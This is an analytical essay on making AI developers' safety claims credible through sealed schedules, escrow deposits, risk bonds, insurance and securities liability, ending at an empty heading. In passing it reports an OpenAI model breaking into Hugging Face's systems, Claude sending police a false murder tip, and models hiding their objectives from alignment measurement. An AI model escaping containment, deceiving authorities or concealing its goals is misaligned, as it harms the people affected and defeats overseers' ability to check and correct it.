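A sealed schedule would solve part of this. Before each large run, a developer could file a sealed entry with an outside registry, giving the planned start date, computing power and expected length. If the developer then announced a delay, it would open the entry to show how far the date had moved. The registry would also show how often the developer's runs start late without any announcement about safety. If a third of them start six weeks late, another delay of that length is only weak evidence of caution.

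Evaluators inside the company could check the rest. METR's staff at Anthropic, who have access much like an employee's, could search the computing records for large pretraining jobs during the six weeks and check whether the 100 employees had changed projects. If Anthropic told them in advance how much it wanted security and alignment to improve, they could also report before the end of January whether it had met that target. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, but nobody outside the company can tell when an extension is necessary without a published standard.

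### How much time the delays buy

Lifland's median estimate is that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its announced length. Anthropic's researchers can use what they discover during the delay when pretraining starts, so the model will begin late but improve faster than it would have in November. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

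In the same essay, Amodei promised that for 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This promise sounds smaller but may matter more. The company calls it an experiment. Amodei has also proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
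|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay of pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every frontier model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every frontier model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every frontier model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
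| 60-day wait after every frontier model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The last two figures come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's. All of these estimates are very uncertain, and those for the 14-day wait assume that the developer keeps it up for years or at least through the whole period of fastest progress.

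The wait has more effect than the longer pretraining delay because it happens again with every model. But it doesn't stop research, which continues with the previous model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and braking from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumes there might be six more generations of Claude once AI starts improving itself. Even if all research stopped during each 14-day wait, six waits would delay it by only 84 days in total.

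The promise also leaves Anthropic some room for interpretation. The company decides which models advance the frontier. The 14 days begin after training, so the wording doesn't clearly rule out using a partly trained version for research. Capabilities research is also often hard to separate from safety research, since a more reliable model is usually a more capable one. But the promise has a start date, an end date and a forbidden activity, so an evaluator with access to records of who used the model, and for what, could check it far more easily than the pretraining delay.

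### What the pauses cost

Neither company has published what its pause cost, but OpenAI's reported finances allow a rough estimate. OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so its expenses were about $19 billion, or $209 million a day. Over 11 days, that comes to $2.3 billion. If the pause wasted a tenth of that through idle chips and staff who couldn't do their usual work, it cost about $230 million.

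The true cost could be much lower. OpenAI had so little spare computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, as Siddiqui reported nine days before the pause began. A company in that position can move chips from training to serving paying customers, so a pause might even bring in money. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did this. The cost could also be higher if the pause let a competitor release a better model first.

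OpenAI's new monitoring may cost more than the pause. The company estimated in August that the monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. In CSET's terms, this is an installment cost, because OpenAI has to keep paying it for as long as the monitoring continues. It is also a better signal than a short pause, because a company that only wanted good publicity would be tempted to cut the monitoring once attention had moved on, although outsiders would need regular figures to notice the cut.

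Anthropic's delay doesn't affect the models it already sells, so the main cost is that revenue from the next one arrives later. If that model would add $10 billion a year to Anthropic's sales, a six-week delay would cost about $1.2 billion. But if research during the delay lets Anthropic finish sooner after pretraining starts, or sell a better model, it will recover some of that cost.

An outsider therefore can't reliably estimate what the developer gave up in either pause, which makes the pauses weak support for a risk claim. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the temporary slowdowns up to early September a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that "we need predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". A developer could partly meet this need on its own by publishing, before its next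 pause, what would trigger the pause, which work would stop and who would decide when to resume.

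## Money held against a claim

Outsiders can read the size of a deposit in a contract, whereas they can only guess what OpenAI and Anthropic gave up by pausing. In an escrow arrangement, a developer hands money to a third party, which returns it if the developer's claim holds up and pays it to someone else if it doesn't. Nobody has to sue the developer or rely on a regulator to collect a fine, and the money is still there if the developer goes bankrupt. In Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026), the bankruptcy lawyer Kelli Norfleet explained that a failed company often has little left by the time environmental costs come up.

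### The terms of a deposit

An escrow agreement has to settle who pays in, how much, who holds the money, what triggers forfeiture, who then receives the money, and when the developer gets it back. For a safety claim, the terms might look like this:

| Term | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model has at most a 1% chance of causing a disaster in the next year |
| Depositor | The developer, from its own cash |
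| Amount | $4 billion |
| Holder | A bank that has no other business with the developer |
| Trigger | Three experts, named in advance, find that the model was a main cause of an event that killed 100 people or did $1 billion of damage |
| Recipient | The victims, then a public fund |
| Return | One year after the claim expires, unless a case is pending |

The bank only holds the money and follows the experts' ruling. On tribal land in the United States, the Bureau of Indian Affairs both holds the money and makes the ruling. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Bureau approves oil companies' bonds, collects the money when a company fails in its duties, and returns the bond when the lease ends. If the bond is too small to cover the cleanup of an abandoned well, the tribe, its citizens or the federal government may have to pay the rest.

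Any money left after compensating victims shouldn't go to the experts, who would then profit from ruling against the developer, or to a foundation the developer controls. The extra year before the developer gets its money back matters because a thief who steals the model in December might not use it until spring.

A developer that understates its risk is more likely to lose the money, though a disaster wouldn't prove that a developer had lied, since a 1% risk comes true one time in a hundred.

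### Why rare disasters need enormous deposits

Suppose an honest developer's model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster this year. A dishonest developer would also like to claim 1%, but its true figure is 5%. Being believed is worth $100 million to each, and any disaster is certain to be detected and lead to forfeiture of the deposit. The deposit must exceed $2 billion ($100 million divided by 0.05) to deter the dishonest developer, and be less than $10 billion ($100 million divided by 0.01) for the honest one to gain from making the claim. With a $4 billion deposit, the honest developer expects to lose $40 million and so has an expected net gain of $60 million, while the dishonest one would expect to lose $200 million and so doesn't make the claim.

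The deposit is so large because even a dishonest developer will almost certainly get it back. If the two chances were one in 10,000 and five in 10,000, the range would be $200 billion to $1 trillion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand. Anthropic could post $2 billion, which is 1.5% of that money, but not $200 billion.

These figures leave out the cost of tying up the money. If a deposit earns two percentage points a year less than the developer could earn elsewhere, both developers lose that 2% whether or not a disaster happens. Writing c for this cost, and p_h and p_l for the honest and dishonest developers' chances of forfeiting, the condition becomes:

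B/(p_l + c) < S < B/(p_h + c)

| Annual risk, honest and dishonest | Yearly cost of tying up the money | Smallest useful deposit | Largest useful deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | None | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 1% and 5% | 2% | $1.43 billion | $3.33 billion |
| 0.01% and 0.05% | None | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| 0.01% and 0.05% | 2% | $4.88 billion | $4.98 billion |

Almost all the cost of the seemingly affordable deposit in the last row is the 2%, which an honest developer pays too. The useful range is less than $100 million wide, and hitting it would require a more accurate estimate of the value of being believed than anyone could make. For very rare disasters, a deposit is therefore an expense like a television commercial, which shows little more than that a company has money.

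Small companies have more trouble posting enough money. A start-up with $50 million in cash can't post $2 billion, although it also gains less from being believed. If it gains $1 million, the amount to post would range from $20 million to $100 million, ignoring the cost of tying up the money, so even the minimum would take 40% of its cash.

A deposit can be much smaller if it depends on an event more common than a disaster, such as a near miss. At the near-miss rates used earlier (10% of quarters for a safer developer and 50% for a riskier one), a developer that gains $100 million from being believed for a quarter would need to post only $200 million to $1 billion. However, this approach relies on an assumed link between near misses and disasters, and near misses are easier to hide.

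### Using someone else's money

A developer that can't spare billions can pay someone else to stand behind its claim. It then has less to lose itself.

| Arrangement | Who pays after a disaster | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow deposit | The developer | The deposit |
| Performance bond | A guarantor, which then bills the developer | A yearly fee, and the repayment if it is still solvent |
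| Insurance | The insurer, up to a limit | Premiums, and any loss above the limit |
| AI risk bond | Investors | The interest it has paid them |
| Deferred pay | Executives, who forfeit it | Nothing directly |
| Wager | Whoever bet the wrong way | Its bet |

The guarantor's fee on a performance bond can partly serve the purpose of a deposit. For a $2 billion bond, a guarantor that doubted it would get its money back from the developer would charge at least $20 million a year if the risk were 1%, and at least $100 million if it were 5%. At the higher fee, a developer would not profit from a false claim worth $100 million. But the guarantor has to be able to tell a dishonest developer with a 5% risk from an honest one with a 1% risk. If it can't, it will charge both the same fee, and the dishonest developer will pay too little for its risk.

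### Oil wells and the price of a small bond

Oil companies in the United States have posted bonds for decades to guarantee that they will plug their wells and restore the land. Unplugged wells can pollute groundwater and leak methane, and a company has little reason to spend money on a well that no longer produces. For most of that time, the federal government required far too little. In 1951 it set the minimum bond for all of a company's leases in one state at $25,000, and in 1960 it set the minimum for a single lease at $10,000. Both minimums were still in force when GAO examined them in 2010, and consumer prices rose more than eightfold between 1960 and 2018.

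In 2018, the average federal bond was worth $2,122 per well, slightly less than in 2008, according to GAO's *Bureau of Land Management Should Address Risks from Insufficient Bonds* (2019). Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a budget watchdog, puts the average clean-up at $71,000, about 33 times as much. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Oil Well Bonds Won’t Cover Cleanup Costs, GAO Says* (2019) reported that about 84% of the bonds were probably too small. Petroleum News quotes GAO's warning that such bonds may give companies no incentive to clean up promptly, because the clean-up costs more than the bond money they would get back.

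Texas provides the best evidence on the effects of a government tightening the rules. A 2001 law required oil and gas producers to buy private cover for damage they might otherwise avoid paying for through bankruptcy. Insurers based their prices on each company's safety record and ability to pay. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses state records to measure the law's effect. Texas phased in the requirement in a nearly random order, so the study could compare firms that already faced it with firms that didn't yet.

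About 6% of producers left the market. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Risky business* (2019), small firms broke fewer water-protection rules and produced less, and those with the worst environmental records left altogether. Large firms' violations barely changed, so a general improvement in the industry probably doesn't explain the drop among small firms. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production.

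In 2015, bonds still paid only one-sixth of Texas's clean-up costs, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). A stake can therefore change behaviour without being large enough to compensate for the harm. In Texas, the bonds changed behaviour partly through insurers, who looked at each company's record and charged risky companies more.

Companies can also escape a bond by selling the well. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, tracked hundreds of thousands of transfers between 1992 and 2023. Low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value firms, and transferred wells were less likely to be plugged. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, which can easily exceed what an old well will ever earn. An AI developer could license a risky model to a poorly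 funded subsidiary. The escrow holder should keep the original deposit until the subsidiary posts an equal one.

Tighter rules may not last, either. The Biden administration raised the federal minimums to $150,000 per lease and $500,000 per state. In June 2026, the Interior Department proposed returning them to $10,000 and $25,000, as Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior announces eased requirements for public lands oil drilling*.

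Fixed amounts would go out of date much faster in AI. A deposit equal to 1% of Anthropic's February 2026 valuation would have been only 0.4% of its valuation by mid-2026. Setting the deposit as a share of revenue or market value could avoid this.

Bonds also favour rich companies. The cost of assessing a company can push the price of a bond above the expected loss, which excludes some small firms that could have operated safely at a profit. In Texas this did limited harm, because the larger firms that took over production had better records. The same may not be true in AI, where the largest companies train the most capable models and so may pose the greatest danger. A rule could exempt developers whose models fall below a capability threshold and set everyone else's deposit according to what their models can do.

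### What insurers can't cover

In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic told prospective investors that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity to cover the harm (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

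Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) also reports that the filing contains uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other people's losses without limit. An uncapped indemnity is a kind of stake, because the company pays more if its products cause more harm, though in practice only up to what it can afford.

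No developer could pay for the largest disasters. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it owes. Such a company has too little reason to prevent losses it can't pay for, because someone else will bear them.

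A deposit can make a claim more believable even when the possible loss is far larger than the deposit, because the $2 billion minimum depends on the value of being believed, not on the size of the disaster. But such a deposit doesn't give the developer enough reason to be careful. Cutting the annual risk of a $16 trillion disaster from 5% to 1% would save society an expected $640 billion a year, but it would save a developer with $4 billion in escrow only $160 million in expected forfeitures.

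The United States dealt with this problem for nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps operators' liability at the most insurance the industry can get. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that victims would get compensation quickly under the cap, but that the cap does nothing to limit the damage. A similar cap for AI would also limit how much the developer has at stake.

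Another approach, described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make rival companies jointly pay any damages beyond what the responsible developer could afford, each in proportion to its riskiness. If the shortfall were $30 billion, a company with a tenth of the group's total riskiness would pay $3 billion, which would give it a strong reason to care what its competitors were doing. The scheme could estimate riskiness from computing power and AI revenue, much as US bank deposit insurance uses formulas to set charges. But those inputs mostly measure size, so a careful large company could pay more than a reckless small one.

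Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government cover uninsurable losses from AI and charge every developer a compulsory fee based on its risk. A survey of experts, including the developers, would set the fees. To encourage honest answers, the government would use the Bayesian Truth Serum. It would ask each expert for an answer and a prediction of what others will say, then reward answers that are more common than predicted. This method can work before any disaster happens, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the experts share.

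For smaller risks, a private market is developing unevenly. Some large insurers have begun excluding AI from their policies, while start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo compete to cover it, according to Trout, who now works for another such start-up. By September 2026, Allen was calling for the government to intervene (*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, 2026). The main difficulty is a lack of historical data, according to AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. Cyber insurance is still immature after two decades, and critics doubt that insurers will ever be able to price something as complex as frontier AI. An insurer's refusal to cover a developer may therefore show only that the insurer doesn't know how large the risk is.

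### AI risk bonds

AI risk bonds would raise money from investors instead. They resemble catastrophe bonds, which insurance companies have sold since the 1990s to cover losses from hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money, called the principal, into an escrow account for a fixed period, typically three to five years for a catastrophe bond. If an event described in the contract happens, the victims get some or all of the principal. Otherwise the investors get it back, with interest for taking the risk.

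The developer defines the bond's trigger before selling it. The trigger might be that the developer's model exploits a loophole in its instructions and causes serious harm, or that it keeps giving confident false answers where accuracy matters. Independent auditors rate the trigger and the developer's precautions, and investors then decide what return to accept. If the trigger is vague or narrow, it should get a poor rating, and the developer should have to pay investors more.

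The public could also use the yield to work out investors' estimate of the developer's risk. In the simplest case, investors care only about their average return and can earn 4% safely. A bond with a 1% chance of losing everything must then promise $1.04/0.99 for each dollar invested, a yield of about 5.1%. One with a 5% chance must promise $1.04/0.95, a yield of about 9.5%.

Real investors dislike large losses, so the proposal's economic model uses a cautious investor, who values a sum w at 1 − e^(−aw), where a measures caution. If a is 2 and the chance of losing everything is p, the total return R on each dollar must satisfy:

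(1 − p)(1 − e^(−2R)) = 1 − e^(−2 × 1.04)

| Chance of losing the principal | Yield for an investor who cares only about the average | Yield for the cautious investor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| 2% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 27% |

Above about 12.5%, the cautious investor won't buy the bond at any yield. These figures exaggerate the effect of caution because the investor in the model puts all its money into either the bond or the safe asset. They still show why a yield of 11.7% shouldn't be read as a high chance of disaster. Changes in the yield would be more informative. If a developer said its new model was as safe as the last one, but the bond's yield rose from 7.7% to 11.7%, investors would be disagreeing with the developer.

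The model also predicts that investors who know more about a system will accept a lower yield, because they see less chance of an extremely bad result, provided they expect the system to do better than the trigger level on average. A developer would therefore save money by disclosing more, though it might also find ways to make its system look more predictable than it is.

The bond's designers acknowledge that their model is theoretical and untested against data, and that it addresses present-day systems rather than extinction. They say that outsiders can't estimate the true risks in advance, and that auditors can certify a developer's precautions but can't predict what its model will do. The scheme also needs standard tests and enough qualified auditors. Because the developer would pay those auditors, the designers suggest assigning them in rotation from an approved pool, banning them from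 consulting for the same company, and having an oversight board check some of their reports at random. A bond doesn't spread many independent risks across one pool of money, as an insurer does, but the full payout is already in escrow, so victims don't depend on an insurer staying solvent.

Auditors cannot predict what a model will do, which weakens the case for treating a bond's yield as a price of risk. If auditors can judge only the precautions, investors who rely on them will reward good procedures whether or not those procedures prevent disasters. Yields are also hard to compare when each developer writes its own trigger. Investors can learn little about which company is safer by comparing a 6% yield on a bond that covers false answers with a 12% yield on one that covers attacks on the power grid.

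AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a similar bond for much larger disasters. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want to be paid 10% to 14% a year, which is the expected loss plus four to six times that amount for the uncertainty. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. Even $500 million is only 0.4% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina, though AI Frontiers thinks the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

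Investors may also dislike the timing of the losses. Hurricanes have little effect on share prices, but an AI disaster would probably push AI shares down just as bondholders lost their principal. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. It also argues that if nobody would buy the bonds at a plausible yield, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But weak demand could equally mean that investors disliked a new and complicated product.

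Both kinds of bond are flawed as a stake, because after a disaster the investors lose their principal and the developer keeps the money it would otherwise have paid out. A developer that has sold such a bond may become less careful. To counter this, AI Frontiers proposes adding a surcharge to the developer's payments that rises or falls with an independent safety rating. The developer could also agree to cover the first part of any loss, for example $100 million of a $500 million payout, so that it loses money before the investors do.

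### Pay held back, and bets on extinction

Deferred pay gives the people who make a company's risk claims a personal financial stake in them. Many banks already hold back part of their senior staff's bonuses for several years and can cancel it if losses emerge. Suppose an AI company's chief executive personally gains $10 million from being believed and forfeits deferred pay if a disaster happens within five years. If the annual risk is 1%, the five-year risk is 4.9%, and the deferred pay would have to be about $204 million for the expected loss to match the gain. If the annual risk is 5%, the five-year risk is 22.6%, and the deferred pay would have to be about $44 million.

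A frontier developer could hold part of an executive's pay against a risk claim, but the form of the pay matters. Company shares would reward the executive for any claim that raised the share price, so a fixed sum would be better. Even so, losing a fixed sum may matter little to a founder whose shares are worth billions. An outside adjudicator should decide whether the executive forfeits the money, since a board may be reluctant to punish a colleague whose claims it approved.

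People who disagree about a risk can also bet on it. An ordinary bet on human extinction doesn't work, because someone who predicts it correctly won't be alive to collect. Refusing to bet therefore doesn't show whether that person is sincere.

Someone who bets that AI will destroy humanity can't collect after winning. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky partly solved this problem. Yudkowsky expected AI to destroy humanity and Caplan didn't, so Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

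The bet is also a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could earn 2% a year above inflation elsewhere, the $100 would grow to about $129, and the bet would be worth taking only if he put the chance of extinction above about 35%. But someone who needed cash might accept the same terms without believing in the danger. Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to pay in 2030. Escrow could guarantee the payment, but Yudkowsky would then have to lock up $200 to receive $100, leaving him with less to spend before 2030 than if he hadn't bet.

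Such a bet is an even weaker test of a company. A developer that warned of extinction would receive the money up front, and most companies would welcome a long loan whatever they believed. A developer that called its technology safe would have to pay its critics now and wait for repayment, which is a better test of the claim. But most critics have far less than the $200 million they would have to pay in 2030.

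Compensation for extinction has the same problem as the bet, since people would have to receive it before they died. If each life is valued at $10 million, a developer that imposed a one-in-a-million annual risk of killing everyone would pay each person $10 a year, or about $80 billion in total. At an annual risk of 1%, it would pay about $800 trillion a year, several times the world's yearly economic output.

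### Disputed triggers and hidden incidents

A deposit worth billions gives both sides a reason to fight over whether an event counts. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. That would have met a trigger based on escapes from a test, but a trigger requiring $1 billion of damage would have led to an argument over how to value the harm.

AI Frontiers compares three triggers for a payout. A court award is likely to identify the responsible company, but victims may wait years for their money. A measurable event, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of computing power, allows a fast payout, but someone has to choose a measurement that reliably indicates a catastrophe. Using total AI-related losses across the industry avoids arguments about which company caused them, but makes careful developers pay for careless ones. AI Frontiers suggests combining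 the first two, so that a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court then decides whether to release it. For a developer's own deposit, the measurable event could instead stop the bank from returning the money until the adjudicator rules.

Developers could also avoid losing a deposit by hiding incidents, and they would gain more from doing so if the deposit were larger. One remedy is to make hiding an incident more expensive than reporting it. Suppose a developer deposits $6 billion and loses half of it for an incident it reports promptly, but all of it if it hides the incident and is found out. If a hidden incident has a 60% chance of being discovered, hiding it costs an expected $3.6 billion and reporting it costs $3 billion, so the developer does better to report. If the chance is 40%, the expected cost of hiding it falls to $2.4 billion, and the developer does better to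 hide it.

Whistleblowers could raise the chance that a concealed incident is discovered. If the agreement gave the employee who exposed one 5% of the forfeiture, the reward would be $300 million, probably more than the employee's shares are worth. A reward like this would also attract false accusations, so the adjudicator would need access to the developer's records before ruling. Large disasters are hard to hide, but a developer could delete the logs that connect its model to one. The agreement should require an outside party to keep copies of the logs, and should treat any unexplained gap in them as a concealed incident.

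## Legal liability for false statements about risk

Escrow deposits bind only developers that agree to make them, but US courts can already order a developer to pay for some false statements about risk, even if it never agreed to put money at stake.

Suits over false statements differ from suits over harm. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might sue the developer for negligence, even if the developer has never made a claim about safety. Now suppose the developer told investors that its safeguards would stop such attacks, when its own tests showed otherwise. If its share price fell when the test results came out, investors could sue over the statement even if no attack had happened.

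| Law | Who can sue | What they must prove | What the developer can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11 of the Securities Act (documents for a public share sale) | People who bought shares in the sale | An important statement was false or misleading | The buyers' losses, up to the offering price |
| Rule 10b-5 (securities fraud) | People who bought or sold the shares, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless; investors must also prove reliance and loss | Investors' losses, plus fines in SEC cases |
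| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices | An order to stop, with fines mainly for breaking the order |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, and anyone who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | A court order and repayment, plus up to $2,500 per violation in prosecutors' cases |
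| AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | The state's attorney general | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |

### Suits by investors

Before a company can sell shares to the public, it has to file a registration statement with the SEC, which regulates US financial markets. Under Section 11, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained a false statement of material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would think important. They can also sue if it left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company lied, or even that it was careless. Directors and the banks that ran the sale can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't.

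Suppose a developer sells 500 million shares at $100 each, and the price has dropped to $70 when buyers sue over a false safety claim. They could recover up to $30 a share, or $15 billion in total, minus any part of the drop that the developer proves had another cause. The developer could owe just as much for an innocent mistake of fact, so its lawyers have good reason to cut any statement it can't prove.

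For statements made elsewhere, investors mostly rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud. It can cover essays, interviews and risk reports, and it also protects funds that buy shares in private companies. But investors have to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, which is hard without internal documents or a witness from inside the company.

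### Opinions and vague praise

Many risk claims are opinions, such as "we believe our models pose a very low risk of catastrophe". In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court explained when an opinion in a registration statement can bring liability. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had said it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued it for taking kickbacks from drug makers. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

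An opinion can still bring liability if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if it misleads by leaving out how the speaker reached it. Investors who read that a company believes it is obeying the law will assume it has asked a lawyer. If it hasn't, or if its lawyers told it the opposite, the opinion may be misleading. By the same reasoning, a developer that calls its model low-risk could be liable if it had barely tested the model or if its own evaluators had concluded the opposite.

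The rule resembles METR's response to Anthropic's February risk report, in which METR accepted the conclusion but not the evidence for it. But a court would ask only whether the company misled readers about its evidence. A developer that discloses that its survey was small and crude faces little risk of liability under *Omnicare*.

Courts also dismiss suits over puffery, which is praise too vague for anyone to rely on. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a case against General Motors and its self-driving car company, Cruise, that shows the limits of this rule. Cruise had called its cars "fully driverless" and "Level 4". The court dismissed the "fully driverless" claims because investors would have understood the phrase to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. It let the "Level 4" claims proceed because an engineering standard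 defines that term and the court could compare the cars with the definition.

The same case shows how a regulator's records can expose a misleading statement. In October 2023, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but the law required it to tell regulators what had really happened. The court found that the two accounts differed enough for investors to pursue claims that Cruise's statements were false and that Cruise knew it.

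AI developers now produce similar pairs of records. If a developer publicly says its model is below the "critical" level defined in its own safety policy, its internal test results may show whether that was true. Pao and colleagues, who advise companies, therefore recommend plain, nontechnical language, which a court is less likely to measure against a definition. This is sensible legal advice, but following it will make a developer's risk claims harder for everyone else to check.

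Investors filed 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from seven in 2023. The suits covered all kinds of claims about AI, and few involved frontier developers, most of which had no publicly traded shares of their own.

### Forecasts and the safe harbour

Congress gave companies extra protection for forecasts in 1995. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* protects a company from private suits over a forecast if the company labels it as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Without such warnings, the company is still protected unless investors prove that the executive behind the forecast actually knew it was false. Some courts have concluded that good enough warnings protect even a forecast the speaker didn't believe.

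The safe harbour doesn't cover statements made "in connection with an initial public offering" (a company's first sale of shares to the public), and it applies only to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC. It therefore didn't cover Anthropic's prospectus or anything the company said while it was private. Since going public in November 2026, Anthropic has been able to use the safe harbour for new forecasts, and it has no duty under the statute to update them if they go out of date.

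Even then, many risk claims don't fit the statute's definition of a forecast, which covers financial projections, management's plans for products and operations, and the assumptions behind them. A promise to release a safer model next year would probably qualify. A statement that the current model's guardrails trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions wouldn't, because it is about the present. An estimate that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone is about the future, but it doesn't clearly fit any of the statute's categories.

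Companies outside the safe harbour have an older, judge-made defence called "bespeaks caution". According to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), it is also available to private companies and generally requires sufficient warnings and no intent to deceive. The standard varies between courts, so a company preparing its first share sale can't be sure that its forecast is protected. Rose, in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, finds it unsurprising that companies in this position don't share their projections.

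### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. According to Nolan, about 94 of its roughly 300 pages list things that could go wrong. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts these risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's share sale. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400, so length alone isn't a sign of unusual danger.

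The content is much more unusual. Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and says people inside the company share this concern. It also warns that models could act harmfully at scale without human involvement. Its models now write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Some models have also become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

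A sceptic could reply that these warnings don't commit Anthropic to anything. Listing a danger isn't a promise to reduce it, and investors who have read the warning will find it hard to complain later that they didn't know. The word "could" also makes a warning almost impossible to falsify, because the warning is equally accurate whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 25%. Amodei's own estimate is between 10% and 25%.

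Other critics think the prospectus is too mild. Mowshowitz found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem and downplays the danger considerably. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that the prospectus says little about risks to people other than investors, and that AI companies should have to write a second prospectus for the public. Section 11 gives this complaint some support, because a hospital patient who never owned Anthropic shares can't sue under it, however misleading the prospectus was about the danger to hospitals.

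State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argues for taking the prospectus seriously because risk factors are legal statements to people deciding whether to buy shares, and buyers can sue if the company understates a danger it knows about. Anthropic's earlier talk of extinction had carried little risk for the company and had helped its brand. The article, published before the prospectus, predicted that Anthropic would describe the danger in ordinary business terms such as regulation and reputation. Anthropic did much of that, but it also used the word "existential".

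Courts have also found that a warning can mislead. Facebook told investors in a 2017 filing that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused some of it. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue because the filing presented the misuse as hypothetical. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without ruling on it.

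If a company warns only that its models might someday act on their own in harmful ways, and it already knows of serious cases, the warning may give investors grounds to sue. Claude, for example, sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder, according to press reports from shortly before Anthropic published its prospectus. A company can avoid this legal risk by disclosing the cases it knows about. Anthropic made a similar disclosure in November, when it amended the filing to state that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

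The filing can also expose false statements made elsewhere. If an Anthropic executive told customers next year that the company could reliably measure its models' alignment, investors could cite the filing, in which the company warned that this ability may decline, as evidence that it knew of the problem.

The threat of liability therefore makes the prospectus's reassurances much more credible but adds little credibility to its warnings. Buyers could recover billions of dollars if Anthropic falsely told them a danger was small, but a buyer who received an exaggerated warning would rarely have lost money because of it. The filing's specific facts and reassurances deserve more weight than the number of pages it spends on catastrophe.

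### Staff who contradict the filing

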